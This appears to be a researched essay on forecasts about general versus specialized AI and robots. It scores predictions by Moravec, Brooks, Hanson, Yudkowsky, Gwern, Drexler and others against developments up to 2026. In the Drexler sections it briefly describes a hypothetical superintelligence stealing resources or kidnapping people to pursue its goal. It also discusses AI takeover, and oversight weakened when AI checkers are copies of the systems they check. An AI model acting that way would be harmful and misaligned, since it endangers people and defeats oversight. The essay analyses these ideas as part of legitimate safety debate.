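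The last few percent of a task can take decades to automate. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon test vehicle crossed the United States and, by Moravec's account, drove itself more than 95% of the way. The first taxi service open to the public with nobody in the driver's seat started 25 years later, in part of metropolitan Phoenix.

Once a language model exists, serving another user costs little, but every additional robot needs its own motors, joints and batteries. The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in October 2025 at $20,000. A robot vacuum costs a few hundred dollars, so NEO's other chores would have to be worth more than $19,000 to a buyer who already wants clean floors. A factory that needs a robot to make the same weld all day may gain nothing from flexibility.

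The economic case for general-purpose robots rests mostly on setup costs. Designing the fixtures and writing the program for a new task often costs more than the robot arm. A robot that could learn the task from a spoken instruction would save much of that money, even if it worked more slowly.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Since 2023, developers have mainly tried to build general-purpose robots with vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2023, is a fairly simple example. The company started with a model that could already answer questions about pictures, having learned from images and text on the web, and trained it further on recordings of people steering a robot arm through everyday tasks.

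The model cuts the camera image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It also converts the words of the instruction, such as "put the apple in the bowl", into lists of numbers. The network processes both together and produces eight whole numbers. One indicates whether the task is finished, three give the change in the hand's position, three give its rotation, and the last opens or closes the gripper.

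The position and rotation numbers run from 0 to 255. If the scale for forward movement goes from 10 centimeters back to 10 centimeters forward, then 192 means about 5 centimeters forward:

−10 + 192 × 20/255 ≈ 5.1

The model generates an arm movement much as it would generate a short sentence. The arm makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats one to three times a second. During training, the human operator's actual movements serve as the correct answers.

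This design lets the robot use what the model learned from the web. When told to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 chose a toy dinosaur, though nobody had demonstrated that instruction. Web data helped it choose which object to grasp but gave it no new ways of grasping, because its movements still came from the robot recordings.

One to three corrections a second is too slow for tasks like folding a shirt. Physical Intelligence's π0 produces up to 50 small movements at a time by starting from random numbers and refining the whole sequence in several passes. This allows smooth control at up to 50 movements a second.

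### Open X-Embodiment

If training on many robots improves performance on each one, a laboratory with a single robot and a small dataset should gain by pooling its data with other laboratories. The Open X-Embodiment project tested this in 2023 with an experiment close to the standard test for transfer. Researchers from 21 institutions combined more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot, covering 527 skills.

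A small general model, RT-1-X, was tested against methods that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots, on tasks such as opening doors and routing cables. It did better in four of five laboratories that had little data, and its average success rate was 50% higher in relative terms (for example, 60% rather than 40%).

With plenty of data, the result reversed. On Google's own robot, a specialized model succeeded in 92% of trials and RT-1-X in 73%, apparently because RT-1-X's small network couldn't absorb so much varied data. RT-2-X, a general model with 55 billion parameters, roughly matched the specialist at 91%. It also learned skills from other robots' data. On skills that appeared only in recordings of a different arm, Google's robot succeeded in 75.8% of trials with RT-2-X and 27.3% with RT-2, which lacked those recordings.

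Both parts of the result fit the general argument for transfer. A specialist with little data benefits from data collected by others, while one with a lot of data may lose its lead once the general model is large enough. But a customer who needs only those skills has little reason to use a vastly larger network just to match 92%.

### Generalists and specialists in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the Toyota Research Institute compared a general model, trained on about 1,700 hours of robot data, with models trained from scratch on a single task. The tests included 1,800 trials on real robots, and the people running them didn't know which model was in control. After fine-tuning on a task, the general model usually beat the single-task one, and it needed only a third to a fifth as much data for that task to reach the same performance. Without fine-tuning, its results were mixed.

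Toyota's experiment shows that general training produces better specialized models, since a model fine-tuned on one task counts as specialized. It is much weaker evidence that a single model can replace them without fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind's 2025 results with Gemini Robotics follow the same pattern. The model could do many short tasks without fine-tuning, but for long tasks such as folding an origami fox or packing a lunch box, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each. It then succeeded in 79% of trials on average, and in every lunch-box trial.

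In April 2025, robots running Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. After training in about 100 locations, the model did roughly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. In November the company trained its next model further, separately for each of several jobs, through trial and error and human corrections. Robots running the specialized versions made espresso for 13 hours, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home and assembled cardboard boxes for a factory. The extra training more than doubled output per hour on some of the hardest tasks, and success rates passed 90% on most of them.

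In April 2026 the company presented π0.7, a single general model that did about as well as those specialized versions at coffee, laundry and boxes without separate fine-tuning. With step-by-step spoken coaching, it also cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer, an appliance that rarely appeared in its training data. Of these results, this is the best evidence for general-purpose systems. However, the company compared π0.7 with its own earlier models, and π0.7 had learned partly from data that the specialized ones produced. A purpose-built box-folding machine with no neural network would be faster than either.

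### Humanoids at work

Humanoid robot companies argue for a general body as well as a general model. Buildings, tools and stairs suit the human shape, so a robot with that shape could in principle take over a job without changing the workplace. Brooks quotes the head of Figure, who contrasts millions of different robots with "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks".

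By the end of 2025, a few humanoids had done real factory and warehouse work. Figure's robots spent about 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. Agility Robotics' Digit had moved over 100,000 plastic bins in a warehouse in Georgia. Both robots had general-purpose bodies but did essentially one job, much as the Unimate had in 1961.

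The International Federation of Robotics reports that most uses of humanoids are still specialized and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. It counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 for commercial or professional use, or one for every 86 industrial robots. Many of them went into pilot projects, so the number doing regular paid work at the start of 2026 was probably well under 10,000. Even if sales tripled in 2026, they would equal about 3% of the 655,000 industrial robots that the federation expected factories to install that year.

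Growth could change this quickly, since 7,000 is a large number for a product that hardly existed in 2022. Brooks (2026) doubts it will. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he repeated his prediction that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also pointed out that walking robots can fall on people, and that cutting the power, the standard emergency stop for industrial robots, may make a balancing robot fall over.

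He does expect many robots called humanoids to succeed, but in different forms for different jobs. He expects some to have wheels instead of legs, or one arm, or suction cups for hands. Both sides could then cite the same machines as evidence that they were right, so anyone making a forecast about humanoids needs to specify whether one robot must be able to switch jobs.

### Waymo and Tesla

A self-driving car does one task, so it is usually defined as a specialized system. Companies disagree about how many places one system should handle. Waymo's taxis carry cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and drive only in areas that Waymo has mapped in detail. Tesla relies on cameras and a neural network, without detailed maps made in advance, because it wants its cars to drive themselves almost anywhere.

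In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, forecast more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The company's taxi service began in June 2025, in part of Austin, Texas, with about 30 cars and a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. Brooks notes that Musk promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025, then in November cut that to doubling the fleet. In January 2026 Tesla started giving some rides with no employee in the car, and in April it added parts of Dallas and Houston. Brooks, a persistent critic, wrote in mid-2026 that every Tesla taxi still had a human driver aboard or following in another car.

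Waymo carried passengers in five American metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 and in ten by late February 2026. By March it was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week. According to Brooks, it stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

Waymo's cars also depend on people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. They could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote employees first. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo pays gig workers to close doors that passengers have left open. Brooks therefore refuses to call the service truly driverless.

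In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like such a service by the start of 2025, but he doesn't count it because it relies on remote staff and the cars still choose some of the stopping places. Most passengers would probably say he was wrong. He has been more accurate about the pace of expansion. He predicted that 50 of the 100 biggest American cities would not have such a service before 2028, and Waymo would have to grow about fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

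Tesla has the broader product if a supervised system counts. Its Full Self-Driving software works on most American roads and had about 1.1 million customers at the end of 2025, but the driver has to watch and be ready to take over. Waymo's system is more autonomous because the company kept to narrow service areas, which let it remove the driver first, and it has since expanded city by city. Its methods have also become more general. In 2024 Waymo researchers presented an experimental driving model built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model.

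### Verdicts

All of these forecasts are at the level of the product, meaning the robot or vehicle that customers use.

| Author and date | Claim | Horizon | Measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, about 1999 | Specialized robots will work in many homes | 2008 | Household robots in use | Held |
| Moravec, 1999 | Universal robots will do almost any simple chore | "Perhaps by 2010"; 2018 or 2020 in other versions | Chores one robot can do | Failed |
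| Gates, 2007 | Most robots will be specialized and won't look human | None | Robots sold, by type | Held |
| Stone and colleagues, 2016 | Commercial robots will stay limited to narrow uses | "Foreseeable future"; the study looked ahead to 2030 | Uses of robots in paid work | Still open; correct so far |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | 2032 | Services open to the public | Failed if remote help is allowed; otherwise still open |
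| Brooks, 2018 | No generally available dexterous robot hands before 2030 | 2030 | Hands on sale | Still open |
| Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Cars operating without a driver | Failed |
| Brooks, 2025 | Dexterity in deployed robots will stay far below that of human hands | 2036 | Manual tasks robots do in regular use | Still open |

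## Forecasts of AI as many separate systems, 2008 to 2019

While Moravec, Gates and Brooks made forecasts about robots, other writers tried to forecast AI as a whole. They disagreed about whether the most capable AI would be one broad system or many narrow ones, and most of them cared about the answer because of safety. A single program that surpassed people at everything might take control of the world, or give that control to its owners. If those abilities were divided among thousands of programs from different companies, none could do much alone.

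### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains both exchanges.

Yudkowsky expected that an AI would start improving its own design. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and within weeks or even hours it would be far more capable than anything else on Earth. He called this "FOOM". He thought that about ten important insights, or possibly just one or two, separated the programs of the time from such a system. He based this partly on the fact that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and he attributed most of the difference in ability to a better design. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on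 an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, and maybe on one from 1996.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools in secret, uses each better tool to improve the others, and emerges when it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its members never became radically productive with their tools, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his improvements helped too little in making further improvements.

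Hanson expected AI to develop the way other industries do, with many firms making different parts and buying the rest from each other. He thought a mind's general design (its "architecture") mattered less than the many facts, skills and habits that people have accumulated (its "content"), so he liked Cyc, the project to write down common sense by hand.

Yudkowsky accepted that a narrow machine could beat people at chess. He doubted that anyone could easily build a machine that approached human performance at biology research but couldn't also learn many other jobs. Of everything the two men said, this forecast bears most directly on whether AI would stay specialized.

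### How each read AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, the immediate predecessor of AlphaZero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from human games and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks, learned only by playing itself, and became superhuman within three days.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program's success as evidence for his side, because it did better without the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. As he understood Hanson's view, such knowledge should have protected the world against sudden jumps in ability, and no single laboratory should have gotten far ahead of everyone else, since it would need parts from many other firms. Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practice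 against itself, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn it.

Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer scientists already had many such tools, including methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and each was superhuman at something. Most real problems still required complicated combinations of tools, and programmers spent most of their effort managing that complexity. One more tool was therefore weak evidence either way. He said the best evidence would be the actual complexity of systems with very broad abilities.

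Hanson was right that a board game could settle little. A program can play itself at Go millions of times, but it can't treat millions of imaginary cancer patients and learn from what happens to them. He had also proposed a fair test, and GPT-3 was the first system broad enough to make the test informative. A programmer can write out GPT-3's design in a few hundred lines of code, but its 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and almost everything the model can do depends on them. So the architecture was simple, as Yudkowsky would have expected, and the content was enormous, as Hanson would have expected. But Hanson had not expected one network to absorb all that content without many separately built parts.

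### Later attempts to score the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 blog post, went through the book for claims that later events could test. For each claim, it considered whether the outcome would have been more surprising to someone who held Hanson's view or Yudkowsky's.

| Question | Hanson's answer | Yudkowsky's answer | Who was closer, according to the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
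| Which will come first, AI or software copies of scanned human brains? | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Can different AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs become standard | Hardly | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help other projects? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Computing power and content | Algorithms | Hanson |
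| Will AI take many small insights or a few big ones? | Many small ones | A few big ones | Probably Hanson |
| How much will AI need existing human knowledge? | A great deal | Little, given the right design | Unclear |

The post gives Hanson a slight lead. Its case on computing power is very strong, because progress after 2012 depended on running neural networks on much more hardware, and Yudkowsky had thought a desktop computer might be enough. On human knowledge, the evidence since 2023 mostly favors Hanson too. Language models first learn from a large part of everything people have written. However, companies now also train them by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check, which resembles AlphaGo Zero's practice games.

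The post leaves out a forecast that counts heavily against Hanson. Zack_M_Davis, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, noted that Hanson had expected AIs to be able to use Cyc's entries well before they could use ordinary human writing. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Language models learned from ordinary writing, and no important one needed Cyc.

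Both men's positions are also now remembered differently from how they were stated. After GPT-3, Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than Yudkowsky's own view was. He recalled arguing that people can design cars without a part of the brain for car design, so a general design should work across many fields. The post reports that a search of the book didn't find this argument. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his remark about biology research, but he never clearly predicted that such a simple network would be enough.

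Hanson was more accurate about the economics of AI, including the importance of hardware and how quickly ideas spread between competitors. But Yudkowsky was closer on whether capable AI would consist of many separate parts.

### Kelly's many kinds of mind

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a more general case for specialization in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay from April 2017. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so no single scale runs from mice through people to superhuman machines. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic, and a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts. He also argued that engineers can't make a device best at everything, because improving one ability means giving up some of another. Kelly therefore expected hundreds of new kinds of mind, most of them specialized, and none better than people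 in every respect.

Kelly's argument applies Norman's point about the Swiss Army knife to minds. A knife's handle has limited room, and a neural network of fixed size has a similar limit. But a company can build a larger network, and training on one subject can help with another. Kelly in effect assumed that negative transfer, where training on one subject hurts performance on another, would usually outweigh that help. His argument about cost was stronger, since a small translation program is much cheaper to run than a giant model that can also answer chemistry questions.

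### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, published in September 2016 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, had already raised a different objection to the idea of AI as a set of limited tools. A tool in this sense computes an answer and leaves the action to a person, as a map program does when it suggests a route. An agent acts, observes the result and decides what to do next. Some people had proposed that companies build only tools, for safety.

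Gwern expected them to build agents anyway, partly because people are slow. Suppose a programming tool suggests a correction, and a person needs ten minutes to try it out and report the result. An agent that runs the test itself in ten seconds can make 60 attempts in the same time. Competition would push companies to remove the person, first in fields such as financial trading where speed matters most.

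Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, while a tool has to learn from whatever its makers provide. The same methods that let a program choose moves in a game can let it make these choices.

This argument is relevant because the most detailed forecast of AI as separate systems also included the claim that general agents would add little. It isn't directly about specialization, though, because an agent can be specialized, like a program that only trades, and a general system need not be an agent. GPT-3, for example, was general but only produced text.

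### Drexler's model of AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known mainly for his early work on nanotechnology, made that forecast at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) grew out of documents he had shared with other researchers since December 2016. It came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI presented GPT-2.

Many writers on AI safety expected AI research to end in an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that could do everything, rewrote itself to become smarter and pursued its own goals in the world. Drexler thought they were picturing AI too much like a person or an animal. Animals have to learn, act and survive in a single body, but engineers can separate these functions.

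He started with services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a client. A bounded service can have very broad knowledge. For example, a translation service receives a text, returns it in another language and stops. Deep knowledge of law, chemistry and history might improve its translations, but it would still only translate, because its developers would have selected it for good translations at low cost, and planning anything else would waste computing time.

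Drexler then defined general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities. No single service has to have this ability. A collection of services becomes general when it includes a service that builds new services, and he called such a collection Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

The definition depends on separating learning from competence. Drexler pointed out that if a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, people would still consider the scientist intelligent. In the same way, a company can train a system in one place, release a version that no longer learns, and train the next version on data collected from millions of users.

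He argued that if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate AI research, which consists of human tasks such as designing networks, preparing data and testing results. Progress could then become extremely fast without any program rewriting itself. The technology as a whole would improve, much as it does in a research community where nobody works on everything.

### One broad task, split among services

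An earlier paper on AI safety had imagined a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer. The system might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, because nothing in the goal ruled this out. Drexler replied that nobody has a good reason to give such a job to one system.

Suppose a charity wants a drug against a rare tumor. The division below combines his outline of how AI could design machines with his account of medical research. The numbers are made up.

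| Service | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The charity's request | A specification: a pill that blocks a certain protein, with limits on price and side effects |
| Modeling | The protein's chemical sequence | Its likely shape |
| Design | The shape and the specification | 10,000 candidate molecules |
| Simulation | The candidates | The 50 that should bind best |
| Criticism, from a competing developer | The 50 candidates | 20, after rejecting 30 as probably toxic |
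| Service development | A request for a missing test, for damage to bone marrow | A new service, trained and checked on known drugs |
| The new bone marrow test | The 20 candidates | 8 that look safe |

People then choose which of the eight to test in a laboratory, and regulators decide whether any may be given to patients. No service in the table has the goal of curing cancer. Stealing a laboratory would not help the simulator do its task, which ends when it delivers 50 names. The service that develops other services makes the collection general because it can fill unforeseen gaps.

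The table leaves out whoever noticed that a bone marrow test was missing. Somebody has to plan the project, follow it for years and change course after failures, which takes broad knowledge and a lasting goal. Drexler assigned this work to people, helped by AI services for planning and management. But as those services improved and people checked them less, the combination would look more and more like the agent he wanted to avoid. He accepted that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents.

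### Why he expected specialized systems

Drexler expected services such as translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer security to run on largely separate systems. "Generality is a challenge, not a default", he wrote, and he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalize across all human knowledge.

His main evidence was the division of labor. A company doesn't merge the jobs of its chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, because each needs knowledge that is of little use to the others. Specialists can also learn their fields at the same time. He admitted that people specialize partly because they learn slowly, but thought similar reasons would apply to machines.

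This is the weakest part of his argument. A chemist who wants to become an accountant has to study for years and can't pass the result on to a colleague, but a company can train a model on both subjects once and then copy it as often as it likes.

Drexler also cited a translation system that Google researchers built in 2017. It contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that sent each piece of a sentence to a few of them. The experts specialized during training, although no one had assigned them specialties. Developers have since adopted this design widely. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Drexler was right that dividing the work would be efficient, but DeepSeek trained all the experts together and released them as one general model, so the design does not support his forecast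 of separate systems.

To connect clients with services, he suggested representing both as vectors, as in vector search. Suppose the first number measures how much a job involves translation and the second how much it involves law, and every vector has length 1. A request to translate a contract might be (0.8, 0.6). A general translation service at (1, 0) gets a similarity score of

0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8,

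while a service for legal translation at (0.6, 0.8) gets

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

The request goes to the legal translator or, if no service scores well, to a service that develops new services. Drexler pictured the services as tiles that gradually cover the space of all possible tasks.

### Why he thought general agents would add little

In a chapter titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler argued that customers pay for results such as a translation or a spacecraft design, and that no single result requires every ability. He argued that combining all the abilities in one agent would not make any of them easier to build, and would remove useful checks. With separate services, a customer can compare several proposals and have a rival system look for flaws in each, but an agent that does everything would be checking its own work.

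Drexler partly agreed with Gwern about speed. He accepted that people who insist on approving each action will lose in missile defense and rapid financial trading. But he argued that strategic decisions allow more time, and that a system good enough to make them could instead offer a person a few excellent options to choose from. He and Gwern disagreed mainly about how much valuable work is like trading. Software development has turned out to be more like trading than Drexler's examples suggested, because it involves thousands of small decisions that a program can test immediately.

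Drexler still thought people would probably build AGI agents eventually unless somebody stopped them, because so many wanted to. He expected capable services to come first, so people could use them to defend themselves.

### Forecast or advice

Drexler presented his model as both a description of how companies develop AI and a recommendation that they continue that way. In his description, companies sell services, AI automates more and more of AI research, and broad abilities come from combining narrower systems. He recommended keeping development separate from use, testing fixed versions before release, having independent systems criticize each other's proposals, and avoiding self-modifying agents with open-ended goals.

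He considered it fortunate that the description and the advice matched, since people follow advice more readily when it agrees with what they are already doing. Mixing the two makes the forecast harder to score, because if companies build risky agents, a defender can say that they ignored the advice, even though the description was wrong.

The definition causes more trouble, because it is so broad that the model could hardly be wrong. Drexler wrote that the "comprehensive" in CAIS means practically the same as the "general" in AGI. His services include one that coordinates all the others behind a seamless interface, so that the whole behaves like a helpful general agent. A customer who talks to an assistant that can do anything would then be using CAIS, whatever its internal structure. Drexler's specific claims about that structure are worth scoring because they can be wrong.

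### The 2023 reassessments

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his report chapter by chapter. He conceded that he had "envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services", whereas one language model could provide many of them. He also conceded that such models "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument about the complexity of general agents, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

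He maintained that the abstract model fit quite well. Companies were adapting general AI models to particular jobs, so in his view generality made specialization easier. This describes products like Vanderbilt's assistant well, but it defends the 2019 report by changing a claim about AI models into one about products. The report had expected the systems themselves to be distinct.

Drexler added a forecast that leading language systems would use several models even for text. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, did combine a fast model, a slower one for hard problems and a router that chose between them. But both models were general, and the router mostly divided questions by difficulty, with no separate model for law or chemistry.

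The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was more critical, writing in 2023 that GPT-4 was "more unified" than a reader of Drexler's earlier work would have expected. Drexler had described a world of modules that people could combine like products in an economy. Instead, there were three big laboratories with three big models. All copies of a model shared the same knowledge and updates, and had much the same values. If such copies became capable agents, Kokotajlo saw little reason for them to split into rival groups that could keep each other in check.

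He was arguing with Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, who criticized the report for overlooking how cheaply companies can adapt one trained model to many tasks. Barnett agreed that GPT-4 wasn't modular but denied that it acted as a single entity. Its copies didn't plan together, and each answered its user's question and stopped, which is what Drexler meant by a bounded service.

Kokotajlo was right about the model and Barnett was right about the product, at least in 2023. Kokotajlo also expected the products to become more like agents, and suggested checking again in two years. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all selling agents that could work on a programming task for a long time without help.

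### The services model in 2026

Drexler's forecast about AI research has held up best. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. This has happened step by step, inside ordinary companies, and the models improve when the companies train new versions. As Drexler expected, companies mostly keep a model's parameters fixed between releases, and today's agents don't retrain themselves while they work. But he was wrong to expect that a range of specialized tools would do the work. General agents do much of it, and they are often the same ones that the laboratories sell to customers. Drexler had thought AI research might produce general, self-modifying agents, but saw no natural role for them in doing the research.

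He expected separate systems to provide separate services, which proved wrong for most work with text. One frontier model can translate a contract, prove a theorem and find a security flaw in a program, three of the services he had listed as candidates for separate systems. In the cancer example, a general model could now do the consultation, the criticism and much of the planning, with different instructions for each. For the modeling, it would still call a specialized program such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. That also fits Yudkowsky's remark about biology. The specialized program does one step of the research extremely well, but the system closest to doing a biologist's whole job can do many other jobs too.

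Whether Drexler was right that general agents add little value depends on what counts as an agent. If an agent is a general system that takes an assignment and works on it for hours, the claim has failed, because customers want such systems. But Drexler was writing about a narrower kind of agent, one that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals without limit, and no company sells one.

Companies have followed some of his advice. They test fixed versions before release and use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems. But the checker is often a copy of the system it checks, or closely related to it, while he wanted critics that differed in their training and knowledge.

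### Verdicts

| Author and date | Claim and level | Horizon | Measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008 | Capable AI will need many separately developed parts and much accumulated content (model) | None | How the broadest systems are built | Held for content; failed for separate parts |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Human-like performance at a job such as biology research will require a system that can learn many jobs (model) | None | Breadth of the systems that come closest | Still open; correct so far |
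| Yudkowsky, 2008 | One AI will improve itself within weeks or hours until it far exceeds everything else (model) | None | Speed of improvement; lead over competitors | Still open |
| Gwern, 2016 | Competition will turn tools into agents (product) | None | Whether AI products act or only advise | Held for software; less so where a person must approve each step, as in medicine |
| Kelly, 2017 | AI will consist of many specialized minds, because no system can excel at everything (model) | None | Whether general models match specialized ones | Failed for most work with text; held for some other tasks, such as chess |
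| Drexler, 2019 | AI will automate AI research step by step, without self-modifying agents (method) | None | How laboratories use AI | Held so far |
| Drexler, 2019 | Different services will run on largely distinct systems (model) | None | Number of models behind the main services | Failed for most work with text |
| Drexler, 2019 | General agents will add little value (product) | None | Demand for general agents | Failed for agents that carry out assignments; still open for self-modifying ones |
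| Drexler, 2019 | Comprehensive services will come before superintelligent agents (product) | None | Which arrives first | Still open |

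## Language models replace task-specific systems, 2018 to 2023

Google presented the language model BERT in October 2018, three months before Drexler published his report. Drexler described separate systems for separate services, which matched the language technology of the time quite well. Four years later, a single model could do most of what those systems had done, often without task-specific training.

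### Three tasks, three systems

In 2017, a company that wanted software to translate documents, answer questions and judge customer reviews needed three systems, each with its own design and data.

Google's translation system had one network that read a sentence and another that wrote it in the new language. Such systems learned from sentences that people had already translated. Researchers commonly used an English–French set of about 36 million sentence pairs. A question-answering system received a paragraph and a question, and marked the words in the paragraph that answered the question. It typically learned from SQuAD, a collection of over 100,000 questions that paid workers had written about Wikipedia articles. For sentiment analysis, Stanford researchers had split 11,855 sentences from movie reviews into phrases and paid people to rate each phrase. Some networks combined the phrases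 according to the sentence's grammatical structure, so that "not" could reverse "very good".

None of these systems could perform another's task. A sentiment model with five possible outputs, from very negative to very positive, can't answer a question about Napoleon. The systems did share vectors for single words, which researchers computed from ordinary text. But "bank" had the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Each system had to learn how words combine from its own labeled examples, which were expensive.

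### BERT

Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google split BERT's training into two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The computer selected 15% of the words, hid most of them and had the network guess what they were. Take the sentence "The bank raised its interest ___ again." If the network gives the right word, "rate", a probability of 60%, its penalty is −ln(0.6), or about 0.5. If it gives "rate" only 5%, the penalty is about 3.0. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty. Guessing well requires a good deal of grammar and, in this example, some knowledge of banks. BERT used the words on both sides of the gap, so the numbers it used to represent "bank" depended on the sentence.

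The second stage was fine-tuning. The larger version of BERT had 340 million parameters and produced 1,024 numbers for each word or piece of a word. To classify reviews as positive or negative, an engineer added 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 new parameters and trained the whole network on labeled reviews. Question answering also needed 2,048 new parameters, half to score each word as the start of the answer and half to score it as the end. Fine-tuning took an hour at most, on far less hardware than pretraining, which took four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

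BERT set records on eleven language tasks. On SQuAD, which was scored by how much the selected words overlapped with the correct answer, BERT scored 93.2 and people scored 91.2. By the middle of 2019, similar models had passed the human score on GLUE, a popular set of nine language tests, and researchers had to put together a harder set.

Each fine-tuned copy of BERT was still a specialized model. A company with three tasks had three models, but now they had the same design and started from the same parameters.

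### From fine-tuning to prompts

OpenAI wanted to get rid of the second stage. Its GPT-2 paper, from February 2019, called existing systems "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned to predict the next word in eight million web pages. The researchers then gave it tasks purely as text to continue. To get a summary, they pasted in an article and added "TL;DR:", which people online often write before a short version.

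GPT-2 could summarize articles and translate text, but it did both poorly. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It scored 11.5 for French-to-English translation on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, while the best system trained without translated sentence pairs scored 33.5. But GPT-2's ability to translate French at all was more informative than its score, because OpenAI had tried to remove non-English pages from the training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text.

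GPT-3, in May 2020, was more than 100 times as large. Users could give it a task by writing an instruction and some examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt, which is the text the model continues. This didn't change the model's parameters, so the examples affected only that one answer, and the next user could give the same model a different task.

On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 got 68.0% right after a single example, matching a system that Facebook had fine-tuned on TriviaQA and that could look things up in Wikipedia. With more examples, GPT-3 reached 71.2%. But it did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%, while a fine-tuned BERT about 500 times smaller scored 69.6%. OpenAI suspected that GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because it read only from left to right, which makes it harder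 to go back and compare two passages.

Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalled that many researchers had scoffed at GPT-3 as a colossal waste for moderate gains. Half a year later, the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award. By 2022 whole areas of research had "basically died off", in Gwern's words. These included text style transfer, which rewrites a passage in another tone, and the automated search for better network designs, which had turned out to achieve less than making a standard network larger. A few groups had the right idea years earlier and trained single models on both text and images, but they didn't have enough data or computing power, and improved versions of conventional image networks outperformed their models.

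GPT-3 was still awkward to use because it continued text and often didn't do what the user asked. OpenAI paid about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers, then trained it further on the results. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a descendant of these models with a chat interface.

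Six months before that, Gwern had forecast that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to such models, and would instead use them behind the scenes, for example to rank search results. Gwern later marked this as the most important wrong prediction in the essay. The most popular product built on these general models was itself general-purpose.

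### Barnett's cost argument

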